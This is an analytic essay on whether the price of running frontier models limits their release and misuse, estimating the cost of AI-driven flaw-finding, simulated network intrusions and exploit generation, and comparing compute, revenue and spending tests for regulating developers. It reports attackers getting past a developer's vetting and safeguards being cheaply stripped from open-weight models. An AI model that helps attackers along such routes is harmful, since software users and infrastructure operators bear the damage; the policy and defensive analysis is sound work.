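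Public evidence is mixed on the argument that chip shortages keep frontier models from being released. OpenAI came close to making this argument when it launched GPT-4.5, saying it was considering whether to keep serving such a large model to developers as it balanced supporting current capabilities against building future models. But it had a cheaper model to offer instead.

Recent price cuts suggest that expense has not kept frontier models from being released. *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models* (Forlini, 2026) describes a price war in which Anthropic set Fable 5.2's prices 20% below those of GPT-6 Astra, and its price for cached text 80% below. Anthropic's revenue growth had slowed in the third quarter, and it was about to go public. A company that valued its chips more for research than for sales would be unlikely to cut prices to attract customers. Anthropic also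 advertises very large uses of the model, such as a team of 1,000 agents that worked for 30 hours on a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. At the earlier rate of $10 per agent-hour, such a run would cost a customer about $300,000.

Anthropic's Model 2 is the best candidate for a model that a developer kept in-house because it was more useful there. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic's staff used it "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data. It was noticeably better than Mythos 5 at many internal tasks, and the company had no plans to release it.

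Anthropic described Model 2 as one of many exploratory versions that it trains without intending to sell. It also said the improvement was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos earlier in the year. Preparing a model for sale requires safety testing and new safeguards, and that work may not be worthwhile for a modest improvement that another model will soon overtake. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 eighteen days after the Axios report.

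## Does expense stop misuse?

Criminals and spies have to pay for long runs too. Price deters them only if a successful attack costs more than it is worth. Failed attempts also cost money, so the cost of a success depends on how often attempts succeed, and on the attacker's time and risk of arrest. In financial terms, an attack is worth attempting if

V > F/n + (c + w + qL)/p.

V is the value of one success to the attacker, and p is the chance that an attempt succeeds. Each attempt costs c for the model and w for the attacker's time, and carries a chance q that the attacker is caught and suffers a loss L. F is the cost of preparation, which is spread over n successes.

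Most of the public evidence on these quantities concerns hacking, because testers can measure success there automatically.

### What it costs to find a flaw

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it also published the cost of several searches for unknown flaws in widely used software. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a search of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. A thousand runs cost under $20,000 in total. The most serious flaw they found was 27 years old and would let an outsider crash a machine over the network.

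The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, an amount almost anyone could afford, but nobody could have known in advance which of the thousand runs would succeed. Runs cost about $20 on average and one in a thousand found the flaw, so the expected cost of finding it was about $20,000. That figure is only a rough guide to the cost of the next search, because the true success rate can't be estimated reliably from a single success.

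The other 999 runs produced several dozen more findings. If there were about 40 in all, each cost roughly $500. Someone who can use any flaw could expect to pay about that much for one, while someone who needs a serious flaw could expect to pay closer to $20,000.

Finding a flaw also doesn't guarantee a working attack. A search of the video software FFmpeg took several hundred runs, cost about $10,000 and found several important flaws, but Carlini and colleagues thought the one they describe in detail would be hard to exploit. Several thousand scans of Linux found flaws that an outsider could trigger, but the system's layered defences prevented the model from turning any of them into a working remote attack. The model did produce working attacks that start from an ordinary user account on the machine.

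### Why $12,500 was a ceiling

The best-known price for an AI attack comes from The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network. An expert would need about 20 hours to complete its 32 steps. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all of them, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

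Each attempt had a limit of 100 million tokens. In *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, the blogger Drew Breunig (2026) put the cost at $12,500 per attempt and $125,000 for all ten. Many people have repeated the $12,500 figure, which matches the price of 100 million tokens at Mythos Preview's output rate of $125 per million.

This is the most an attempt could have cost. An agent mostly re-reads cached text, which is far cheaper than output, and a run that finished early would have used fewer than the 100 million tokens allowed.

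AISI published more realistic prices for other models in July. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives these costs for a run of 100 million tokens:

| Model | Weights | Cost of the run | Average per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 | Closed | $85 | $0.85 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | $46 | $0.46 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Open | $1.19 | $0.01 |

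Mythos Preview's list prices were five times those of Opus 4.6. With the same mix of tokens, a full run would have cost about $425, about a thirtieth of $12,500. No model in AISI's earlier tests finished the network with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a completed run probably cost between $130 and $425. Counting the seven failed runs, the cost per success would have been $1,100 to $1,400. These are estimates, because AISI did not publish the cost of the three completed runs.

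The prices in the table are not the prices of successful attacks either. GLM-5.2 stalled at around step 11 on average, and DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far than Anthropic's older Sonnet 4.5. A price of $1.19 per run doesn't help an attacker if no run succeeds. The open-weight models did save money on easier tasks. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. AISI used the developers' advertised prices but ran the open-weight models through other companies, so its bills may have differed.

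A price for completed attacks became available in December, when Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reported that each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro on AISI's newer networks cost about $42. The model completed the first of these, a small company network, in three of ten attempts. If $42 covers only the successful run, and failures cost about the same, the expected cost of a success is $140. On a harder version of the network, where the model succeeded once in ten attempts, the expected cost is $420.

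Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the expected cost per success is between $65 and $630. Most criminals could afford even the top of that range.

### How the ability spread

In early April, only Mythos Preview could finish The Last Ones, and only organisations that Anthropic had vetted could use that model. GPT-5.5 then became the second model to finish, succeeding in two of ten attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

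By late July, four closed models on public release had finished it, and so had Kimi K3, whose developer was about to publish the weights. AISI tested Kimi K3 jointly with CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI. The results in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) show that Kimi K3 was much less reliable than the best closed models:

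| Model | Weights | Full completions in 10 attempts | Average step reached, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, in April | Closed | 3 | 22 |
| Best closed models, by July | Closed | 6 and 7 | 28.5 |
| Kimi K3, in July | Open | 1 | 17 |
| GLM-5.2, in July | Open | None | 11 |

In a separate test of 41 tasks, Kimi K3 also never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the strongest models did so on about 20.

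GLM-5.3 followed in August. Its Chinese developer, Z.ai, held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen the model's controls because it considered the model so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models comparable to Mythos Preview were now available to malicious users, about five months after Mythos Preview was announced. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but CAISI had also ranked GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for hacking in its own assessment.

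Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November, was the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5 on AISI's newer networks. On the small company network, Mythos 5 succeeded twice in ten attempts and Kimi K3.1 Pro three times, a difference that could easily be chance.

Several groups have estimated how far open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking:

| Source | Open-weight model | Closed model or level it matched | Lag |
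|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests | Models from January to September 2025 | Closed frontier | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Closed frontier on its cyber index | 6 to 7 months |
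| AISI, newer networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro (weights in November 2026) | Mythos 5 (June 2026) | About 5 months |

CAISI and AISI agree on GLM-5.2's short-task skills, and Epoch AI puts open-weight models' lag near the top of AISI's range. In July, AISI warned that its estimate did not show whether open-weight models could repeat Mythos Preview's large jump. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concludes that the gap has broadly held, so open-weight models have now repeated that jump.

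Waiting a few months therefore helped an attacker without approved access to Mythos more than a bigger budget could have. CAISI and AISI both warn that users can cheaply remove a model's safeguards once its weights are public.

Open-weight models may catch up with the latest closed models after a similar lag. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved the Zero Energy network in every completed run, though AISI had switched off their hacking safeguards for the test. Kimi K3.1 Pro couldn't solve it. AISI reports that Zero Energy has stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted route in. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, so a lag of four to seven months would bring an open-weight equivalent between January and April 2027. Martin reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also expects open-weight models to reach the abilities of today's best closed models in 2027.

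### Is security a contest of spending?

Models in AISI's test were still making progress at 100 million tokens, so Breunig argued that defenders must spend more on finding flaws than attackers spend on exploiting them. He compared this to proof of work, the system in which cryptocurrency networks reward whoever does the most computation.

On this view, cheaper tokens don't help defenders, because attackers' tokens get cheaper too. An attacker will spend up to the value of a successful attack, and the defender has to spend more than that. Breunig expects software teams to add a hardening stage in which agents look for flaws until the budget is spent. He also thinks shared open-source software will become more valuable, since many companies can pay to secure the same code, although popular code also attracts attackers with larger budgets.

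A simple model supports part of this argument. Suppose a program has B flaws that an AI model could find, and each run has a small chance s of finding any particular one. If the defender makes D runs and fixes everything they find, and the attacker then makes A runs, the attacker will find on average

B × e^(−sD) × (1 − e^(−sA))

flaws. The table assumes 40 flaws. The first attacker can afford enough runs to find 63% of whatever remains, and the second has unlimited money.

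| Defender's spending, relative to the first attacker's | Flaws the first attacker finds | Flaws the second attacker finds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3 | 40.0 |
| Equal | 9.3 | 14.7 |
| Twice as much | 3.4 | 5.4 |
| Three times as much | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Five times as much | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The defender has to do more than match the attacker's budget, because the attacker may need only one missed flaw. But a program has a limited number of flaws. Once the defender has fixed nearly all of them, even unlimited spending gains the attacker little, whereas in proof of work more spending keeps helping.

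The contest starts again when developers add new code or a better model can find flaws that earlier ones missed. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview found a flaw in a part of FFmpeg that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting it. Anthropic also asked models to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. If both made about the same number of attempts and used about the same number of tokens, each success cost roughly 18 times as much with Opus 4.6, despite its much lower price per token. Getting a better model first can therefore matter more than outspending the other side.

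Defenders got Mythos Preview first. Fasano and colleagues report that the vetted organisations used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Epoch AI reports that the security company Palo Alto Networks said frontier models had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. At the OpenBSD rate of roughly $500 per finding, 10,000 flaws would cost $5 million to find, a small sum for the large technology companies in the programme.

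Fixing the flaws is slower than finding them. When Anthropic announced the model, software maintainers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the potential flaws it had found. To avoid overwhelming maintainers, Anthropic had hired security professionals to check reports before sending them. Breunig's comparison of budgets leaves out the limited time of these professionals and maintainers, which more tokens don't increase.

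A defender's work can even help an attacker. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 access to security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model produced a working attack on each of six recent versions of the browser, at about $1,000 per version. Because the attacker could start from the defenders' research, it didn't have to spend as much as they had.

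In the same study, Ament and colleagues spent about $100,000 on similar attacks against Google's Chrome browser, and none succeeded. They caution that better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might have changed the result. Still, research spending on the two browsers was similar and the outcomes were opposite, so the attacker's budget can't have been the deciding factor.

People disagree about whether shared defences can keep up with attackers. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, who says a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. His company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against the OpenAI agents that broke into its systems. Henry Papadatos, of the AI safety non-profit SaferAI, calls this view overstated. He says a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week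 but a hospital can't. Both can be right, because a company that can update all its software overnight gains much more from a shared fix than a hospital does if it has equipment it can't easily replace.

### What still limits attackers

When a model is this cheap, most of an attack's cost comes from other things. Suppose an attempt costs $42 for the model and $200 for the attacker's time, and carries a 1% chance of a penalty the attacker values at $50,000. With a 30% success rate and no preparation costs, each success costs the attacker about $2,470 on average. The amounts other than the $42 are illustrative.

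| Change | Expected cost of a success |
|---|---|
| None | $2,470 |
| The model becomes free | $2,330 |
| The model costs ten times as much | $3,730 |
| The chance of getting caught rises from 1% to 5% | $9,140 |
| The success rate falls from 30% to 3% | $24,730 |

Making the model ten times more expensive raises the cost by half. Making attacks ten times less likely to succeed raises it tenfold.

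Attacks succeed less often against well-defended networks, though nobody has published a good estimate of how much less often. AISI's simulations start after the attacker has gained access to the network, and they have no human defenders. The Last Ones also didn't penalise actions that would set off an alarm. AISI therefore says its results don't show that models can break into well-defended organisations. Two OpenAI models' success on Zero Energy makes strong defences look less reassuring than they did in April, but that network had no human defenders either.

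Repeated attempts on a live network risk detection. If each attempt has a 20% chance of alerting the defenders, the chance of making ten attempts unnoticed is 0.8^10, or about 11%. An attacker searching a private copy of a program for flaws can repeat the search a thousand times without the target knowing. Cheap tokens therefore help attackers more with finding software flaws than with moving through a network.

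Some defences work mainly by making an attack tedious. Carlini and colleagues expect these to weaken, because a model can work through tedious steps quickly and cheaply. They expect defences that block an attack outright to hold up better.

Skill is becoming less of a barrier. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight and had a working attack by morning. But they had a frontier model and many expert colleagues. Ament and colleagues tried to imitate an unsophisticated hacker, yet spent more than $100,000 on their Firefox research, including preliminary tests and a realistic practice environment. A real attacker might spend less, but would still have to know what to build.

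Account checks, such as Anthropic's vetting for Mythos, are a barrier only for models that a company controls. The company can also monitor how customers use those models. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that in late 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which attackers had used Claude to automate 80 to 90% of their operations. The attackers had got past Anthropic's checks, but Anthropic could still monitor their use and cut them off. The developer of an open-weight model can't do either to someone who runs it privately. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. That is about a ninth as many as Kimi K3, so running it privately also takes a much smaller server.

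A biological attack would also require physical work. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares models with PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols, but a written plan doesn't supply materials, equipment or practical experience. Those requirements don't get cheaper when token prices fall. It is uncertain how much they would hold back someone with an expert-level AI adviser, and neither the price of a run nor a test of written answers can show this.

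### A single attack or a campaign

The Firefox study shows how preparation costs favour attackers who plan to continue. With $100,000 of preparation and $1,000 for each version of the browser, the average cost per version is

$100,000/n + $1,000.

One attack costs $101,000, but the average cost falls to about $17,700 for six attacks and would fall to $2,000 for a hundred. A single working attack can also reach many people. If 10,000 people visited the attacker's page before their browsers updated, the $1,000 cost of an additional attack would come to 10 cents per victim.

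Firefox now updates every week, so each attack soon stops working. An attacker who wanted to keep up for a year would need 52 versions of the attack, bringing the first-year bill to $152,000. The bill could be much higher, because the attacks on the most recent versions also relied on a second flaw that was still secret at the time. Ament and colleagues reported that flaw and Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, has since fixed it, so a long campaign would have to keep finding replacements.

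Most of the expense of testing also comes from repetition. AISI reports that no single run cost as much as $60 in its hacking tests with a limit of 50 million tokens. Runs of 1,000 iterations by its partner Irregular cost up to $20 each on average for most hard challenges and nearly $100 for a few.

Cheap attempts change whom criminals attack. When each attempt took days of skilled work, they had to choose valuable targets. *Failure got cheap* argues that once the cost falls a thousandfold, attackers stop selecting targets and make more attempts. At $42 each, attempts on 1,000 small companies would cost $42,000 in model fees. A 5% success rate would give 50 successes at $840 each. A small company that was never worth a week of a skilled hacker's time could then become a target, if the attacker already had a way into its network.

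A lone criminal can afford a $42 run or a $1,000 attack, but probably not $100,000 of preparation. That protection can disappear quickly if someone shares the finished tools, because the preparation cost, F, falls to almost nothing for everyone who gets a copy. An organised group can also split the cost among its members and recover it over many victims.

The price of these runs is trivial for a state. A government may value access to a rival's network at millions of dollars, and it already employs skilled hackers whom it can protect from arrest at home. Its main concerns are discovery and retaliation. It could do much of this work before AI, so cheap agents mostly let it attack more targets at once. They make a bigger difference to people who had the motive to attack but lacked the staff or skill.

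## Should policy rely on cost and spending to tell who needs oversight?

If a successful hacking run costs $42, a regulator can't learn much about who might misuse a model from the price of running it. Lawmakers mostly look at the cost of creating models instead. The European Union, California and New York all decide which developers have extra duties based on the amount of computation used in training, and the two states also consider revenue. These tests make sense if models improve mainly because developers spend more on training, but less sense if anyone can get a similar improvement by spending more on each run.

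### Ord's argument

Ord raised this problem in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025) in February 2025, a few months after OpenAI announced its first reasoning model. That October, he published a revised version with more cautious conclusions, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025).

For years, developers had improved their models mainly by scaling up pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Ord thought this was running into limits, perhaps for lack of good data, and that extra inference would drive much of the progress instead. The consequences depend on whether customers pay for that inference on every run, or the developer pays for it once, during training, to produce material for the next model to learn from.

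The original essay gives a rule of thumb for converting one kind of computation into the other:

log₁₀(effective training) = log₁₀(actual training) + 0.7 × log₁₀(extra inference).

If a developer trains a model with 10^24 arithmetic operations and an operator then runs it with 10,000 times the usual inference, the rule gives 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, so the model performs roughly like one trained with 10^27 operations. A model trained with a tenth of a legal compute limit would need about 27 times the usual inference to match one trained at the limit. But the research Ord cites supports any value from 0.5 to 1 in place of 0.7, so the true figure could be anywhere from 10 to 100 times. Gains also tend to level off after inference has grown by a few factors of ten.

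### What happened to the predictions about deployment?

Training has produced faster progress than the slow pace Ord's deployment scenario assumed. On AISI's simulated company network, GPT-4o would have needed a budget about 100 million times as large to match Opus 4.6. Customers now spend far more on inference, but on much better models.

Ord's first prediction was that developers could run fewer copies of a new model. After training a model, a developer can run it on the same chips, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had estimated that those chips could run millions of copies. If each task takes 100 times as much inference, the chips can handle only 1% as many tasks. That arithmetic is correct, but developers have also bought more chips. At the low estimate of 25 tokens per second per chip, the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could have run roughly 4 to 7 million agents at the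 speed of those in the Bun port, if the chips were used for nothing else.

He also expected the first human-level systems to be expensive, perhaps more expensive than people, which would have given safety researchers and politicians time to study them before they changed the economy. That has mostly not happened on well-specified software tasks, where recent models cost about 3% of what people do. Cost does slow the spread of the very best models. Schneider Electric's head of AI told Fortune (2026) that the company can often use relatively cheap models instead of the latest ones.

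Ord thinks stolen weights should matter somewhat less, because a thief avoids the training bill but still has to pay for every run. This is true of a thief who wants to serve millions of customers, but Ord added in his revision that it may not be true of someone who needs only a few results, such as information for making a weapon. The hacking tests support this exception. At list prices, taking over AISI's network with Mythos Preview cost an estimated $1,100 to $1,400 per success. A thief with the weights could easily have paid that, and would also have escaped Anthropic's vetting and monitoring.

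Ord similarly predicted that open-weight models would become less attractive and less dangerous if users had to pay for heavy inference. Instead, they have become more popular. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) quotes Augusto Marietti, the head of the software company Kong, who said their use had surged in the past quarter because flagship models are "too expensive". Ord was comparing an open-weight model that needs a lot of inference with an equally capable model that needs little, whereas customers are choosing between an open-weight model and a closed one that also needs a lot of inference and costs more per token.

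Ord's prediction that performance would be unequal, both between tasks and between users with different budgets, has held up better. He was also right that developers would change how they charge because costs grow with use, and they have moved from flat plans to metered billing. Smaller companies have found more room in the industry, as he thought they might, though cheap ways to copy the leaders' progress probably helped them more than the cost of inference did.

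A large training run works best with its chips in one place, while copies of a finished model can run almost anywhere. Ord also predicted that this would weaken data-centre monitoring, export controls on chips and rules that make cloud companies check their customers. Such checks could be hard to apply to a model like GLM-5.3. At 4 bits per parameter, its 320 billion parameters take up half the memory of four H100s, which rent for about $288 a day. A rule strict enough to catch that rental would also catch many ordinary businesses.

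Ord's last prediction was that training-compute thresholds would become less useful. His original essay warned that inference could "break" this approach, while the revision says inference complicates it. The milder version looks right, although extra inference is only part of the reason. By a common rule of thumb, pre-training takes six operations per parameter for each token of text. Even if GLM-5.3 uses all its parameters for every token, it would have to train on 52 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in California and New York. GLM-5.3, which Anthropic's researchers consider comparable to Mythos Preview, could therefore be below that threshold, unless reinforcement learning pushed it over.

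To repair the thresholds, Ord suggests that a law could set a lower limit, perhaps 10^24, for models trained to use a lot of inference. Regulators could also rely more on tests of what a model can do with a large token budget. Both changes would make it harder to tell in advance which models the law covers. As the original essay points out, a threshold that counted inference at deployment would regulate how people use a model, when the aim was to identify dangerous models.

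### What if developers use the inference for training?

A developer can also let a model reason at length, train a new model to reach the same answers quickly, and repeat the process with the new model. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that taught itself the board game Go. Its neural network suggested moves, and a search through possible continuations improved on those suggestions. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the search's choices, so the next search started from better suggestions.

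After 40 days and 29 million games, AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185, compared with 3,739 for the earlier version that beat the champion Lee Sedol. Even without search, the final network played at a professional level. If similar training worked for language models, much of the ability that customers now pay for on every run would be built into the weights, making them more valuable to steal.

Ord predicted that this kind of training would leave outsiders knowing less about the best models, and that it could speed up progress. Outsiders do know little about the best models in late 2026. For example, Anthropic has not released Model 2, and it redacted parts of METR's assessment. The EU's threshold counts inference used in training, but Ord notes that it requires oversight only when a developer puts the model on the European market.

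Progress has probably sped up too, at least at Anthropic, but METR attributes most of the speedup to AI helping with research, which is different from repeated distillation. Ord himself cautioned in October 2025 that no developer was known to have made the method work for language models.

### Compute, revenue or research spending

Laws and proposals use three main tests to decide which developers to cover:

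| Test | Where it applies | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | EU | 10^25 operations |
| Training compute and revenue | California and New York | More than 10^26 operations, and for most duties more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year |
| Annual research spending | Proposal by Ball and Ramakrishnan | More than $1 billion last year, or planned for this year |

A fixed compute limit is easy to state but goes out of date. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) cites Epoch AI's count of at least 30 models above the EU's limit by June 2025, when only a handful were above the American one. Epoch projects that by 2030, 357 models will exceed the EU limit and 239 the American one. Most of those models would be far from the frontier. The EU can adjust its limit and designate a model below the limit as a systemic risk because of the model's capabilities. The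 state laws don't explicitly allow such designations, though California requires an annual review of its definitions, according to an analysis from the California Legislature.

California added its revenue test to protect small companies. The threshold was originally $100 million, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis (2025), and ended up at $500 million, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Anthropic earned that much about every four days in the first nine months of 2026.

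New York at first planned to define large developers by their spending. A bill on the New York State Senate website set the thresholds at more than $5 million on computation for a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the state later adopted California's revenue test instead. The change takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

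The amendments in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* partly address Ord's concern about unreleased models. They require large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. But because only developers that pass a revenue test count as large, a company that raised billions of dollars and trained a powerful model but sold nothing would be exempt.

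### Why regulate the company?

A test based on research spending would cover that company. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) suggests $1 billion a year as an illustrative threshold. Once a developer passes it, the law would apply to how the whole company trains, tests, stores and uses its models.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies to banks. Regulators can approve a drug because it stays the same after it leaves the factory, but they supervise the bank itself because a failure inside it can make a safe financial product risky overnight. AI developers also change their products constantly, and a company's size and spending change more slowly than its models do.

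A rule about individual models could also miss risks that have little to do with any one model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It might also combine a skilled agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge with a weaker model that has it.

Regulating the company also avoids arguments about what counts as a new model. Developers constantly adjust their models and connect them to new tools, and a law requiring a report after every change would be unworkable. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest regular reports on major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies, with extra reports before especially risky decisions.

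They considered making dangerous capabilities the trigger for oversight, but thought this would discourage developers from looking for them. Researchers also disagree about how to measure these capabilities. They often first appear during training, when they are hardest to assess. A spending test would apply before anyone had settled these questions, and would give regulators a reason to gather the evidence.

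A company could try to avoid the test by splitting its research among several subsidiaries. But courts and regulators already have ways to treat such companies as one, and few AI developers are large enough to do this unnoticed. *California SB 53* (2025) defines affiliates to include companies under common control, and the state counts their revenue together.

### Who escapes all three tests?

Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that their approach would not be enough if dangerous capabilities became widespread. For hacking, this has begun to happen, and some of the people and companies involved would escape all three tests:

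| Actor | EU compute test | California and New York | $1 billion in research spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading developer, such as Anthropic | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| New company that spends $2 billion on a frontier model and sells nothing | Covered | Lighter duties only | Covered |
| Follower that spends $600 million a year | Depends on the model | Depends on the model and sales | Not covered |
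| Company that runs 10,000 agents on another developer's model | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Criminal group that downloads an open-weight model | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The follower resembles Z.ai, whose total spending in early 2025 ran at about $624 million a year. It released GLM-5.3 the following year. Z.ai may have spent much more in 2026, but $1 billion is not a safe lower bound on the cost of a model with dangerous hacking skills. Li (2026) reports in *China’s AI models are closing the gap with overseas rivals* that leading Chinese models may cost about a tenth as much to train as their foreign rivals.

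Lowering the threshold to $100 million would cover more followers, but also many companies that pose little risk. It still wouldn't affect someone who downloads the finished weights. New York's law applies to people who train or start to train frontier models, so a group that only runs such a model has no duties under it.

A company running 10,000 agents would spend about $876 million a year, more than most AI developers spend on research, but none of it would count as research spending. Its agents could cause serious harm through bad instructions or poor supervision, even if the model's developer had followed every rule. Sexton makes the related point that rules about models don't cover agent systems, which combine a model with software that lets it control a computer.

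Lawmakers could regulate uses instead, but Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that this can burden far more people. They cite a Texas bill that would have required companies to write risk plans if they use AI in decisions about jobs, loans and other services. They think an employer could have needed a plan just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. A narrower rule might cover only companies that run thousands of agents at once, but it would not cover a criminal group running ten.

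### How to make an expensive model look cheap

A spending test also needs an agreed way to count spending. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) shows how much the total depends on what a developer includes. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported less than $6 million in direct development costs for its V3 model. That figure left out the cost of R1, a stronger model whose outputs DeepSeek used to train V3.

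An invented project shows how large the difference can be:

| Expense | Full count | Final run only |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments and abandoned versions | $600 million | $0 |
| A larger model that teaches the final one | $300 million | $0 |
| Training data | $100 million | $0 |
| Final training run | $200 million | $200 million |
| **Total** | **$1.2 billion** | **$200 million** |

The full count is above a $1 billion threshold, and the narrow one is far below it. The proportions are realistic, since Epoch AI estimates that experiments also took up most of OpenAI's research computation in 2024. Casper and colleagues therefore want developers to count everything they spend on a project, including failures, and to give regulators an itemised report that auditors can check.

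Casper and colleagues would let developers leave out the cost of open models and data that they get free from others, because that cost is often impossible to trace. This could create a loophole, since a developer could publish a half-finished model, download it again and report only the cost of finishing it. To close it, they suggest counting the cost of anything the same developer released within about six months before the project began. A company that spends $1 million improving somebody else's powerful open-weight model would still report only $1 million, and Casper and colleagues leave regulators to decide how to treat such cases.

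The other exemption covers work that only reduces risks to society, so that the law doesn't discourage safety testing. Developers would have to justify each exemption, because they would have an incentive to label ordinary improvements as safety work.

Casper and colleagues also recommend separate limits for cost and compute. Expert-written text is expensive but takes no computation to produce, while model-written text can be cheap but require a lot of computation. A developer can stay below a single limit by switching from one to the other, but will find it harder to stay below both.

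Reported spending also depends on how a developer prices the tokens it uses itself. A thousand researchers who use AI at the rate of OpenAI's median researcher would use $600 million worth of tokens a year at list prices. If serving costs a quarter of the list price, the same work costs the company $150 million. Unless the law specifies which price to use, two developers that do identical research could report very different totals.

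Ball and Ramakrishnan's test avoids some of these tricks. It adds up research across the whole company for a year, so a developer gains nothing by assigning an experiment to a different model. The developer could still describe research as customer service or safety work, so the itemised report would remain useful.

### The adaptation buffer

Even perfect spending records wouldn't help regulators find someone who uses a cheap copy of an existing model. *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, by the policy researcher Toner, explains that a government can track the most advanced AI by watching the few developers with the largest budgets, but that keeping a particular ability, such as hacking a power grid, away from criminals is harder because that ability keeps getting cheaper.

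Toner thinks that trying to keep dangerous AI from criminals indefinitely would become intrusive and would still fail. She compares it to a world in which nuclear weapons needed less uranium every year. At first, inspectors could watch a few large facilities, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

She proposes using what she calls the adaptation buffer, the time between when experts can clearly see that a dangerous ability is coming and when it is widely available. Defenders can use it to repair software, train the operators of critical infrastructure, stockpile protective equipment or improve disease monitoring. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had already argued that controlling how AI spreads becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that society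 should also prepare for its effects.

Based on the measured lags, the buffer for hacking is about four to seven months after a closed model's release. Forecasts were slightly longer. SC Magazine UK's *More Mythos-like models are coming* reports that Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to twelve months. It took about five months from the announcement of Mythos Preview, or six and a half from the day Anthropic's staff began using it.

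An ability that is expensive to use gives defenders longer. The attacker needs both a model and enough money to run it, so the buffer lasts until the later of two dates:

buffer = the larger of L and ln(P/B) / ln(g),

where L is the lag before open-weight models catch up, P is the initial cost of a success, B is the attacker's budget and g is the yearly fall in price. With a lag of four to seven months and prices that fall 5- to 10-fold a year, this gives:

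| Initial cost of a success | Buffer against an attacker with $1,000 | Buffer against an attacker with $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $420 | 4 to 7 months | 4 to 7 months |
| $10,000 | 12 to 17 months | 4 to 7 months |
| $100,000 | 24 to 34 months | 4 to 7 months |
| $1 million | 36 to 52 months | 12 to 17 months |

The $420 is the expected cost of a success with Kimi K3.1 Pro on the harder version of AISI's small company network. At that price, cost does not lengthen the buffer. The longer estimates assume that prices for expensive attacks fall as fast as prices have on science and mathematics tests, but nobody has measured whether they do. Someone could also end the buffer early for everyone by sharing a tool.

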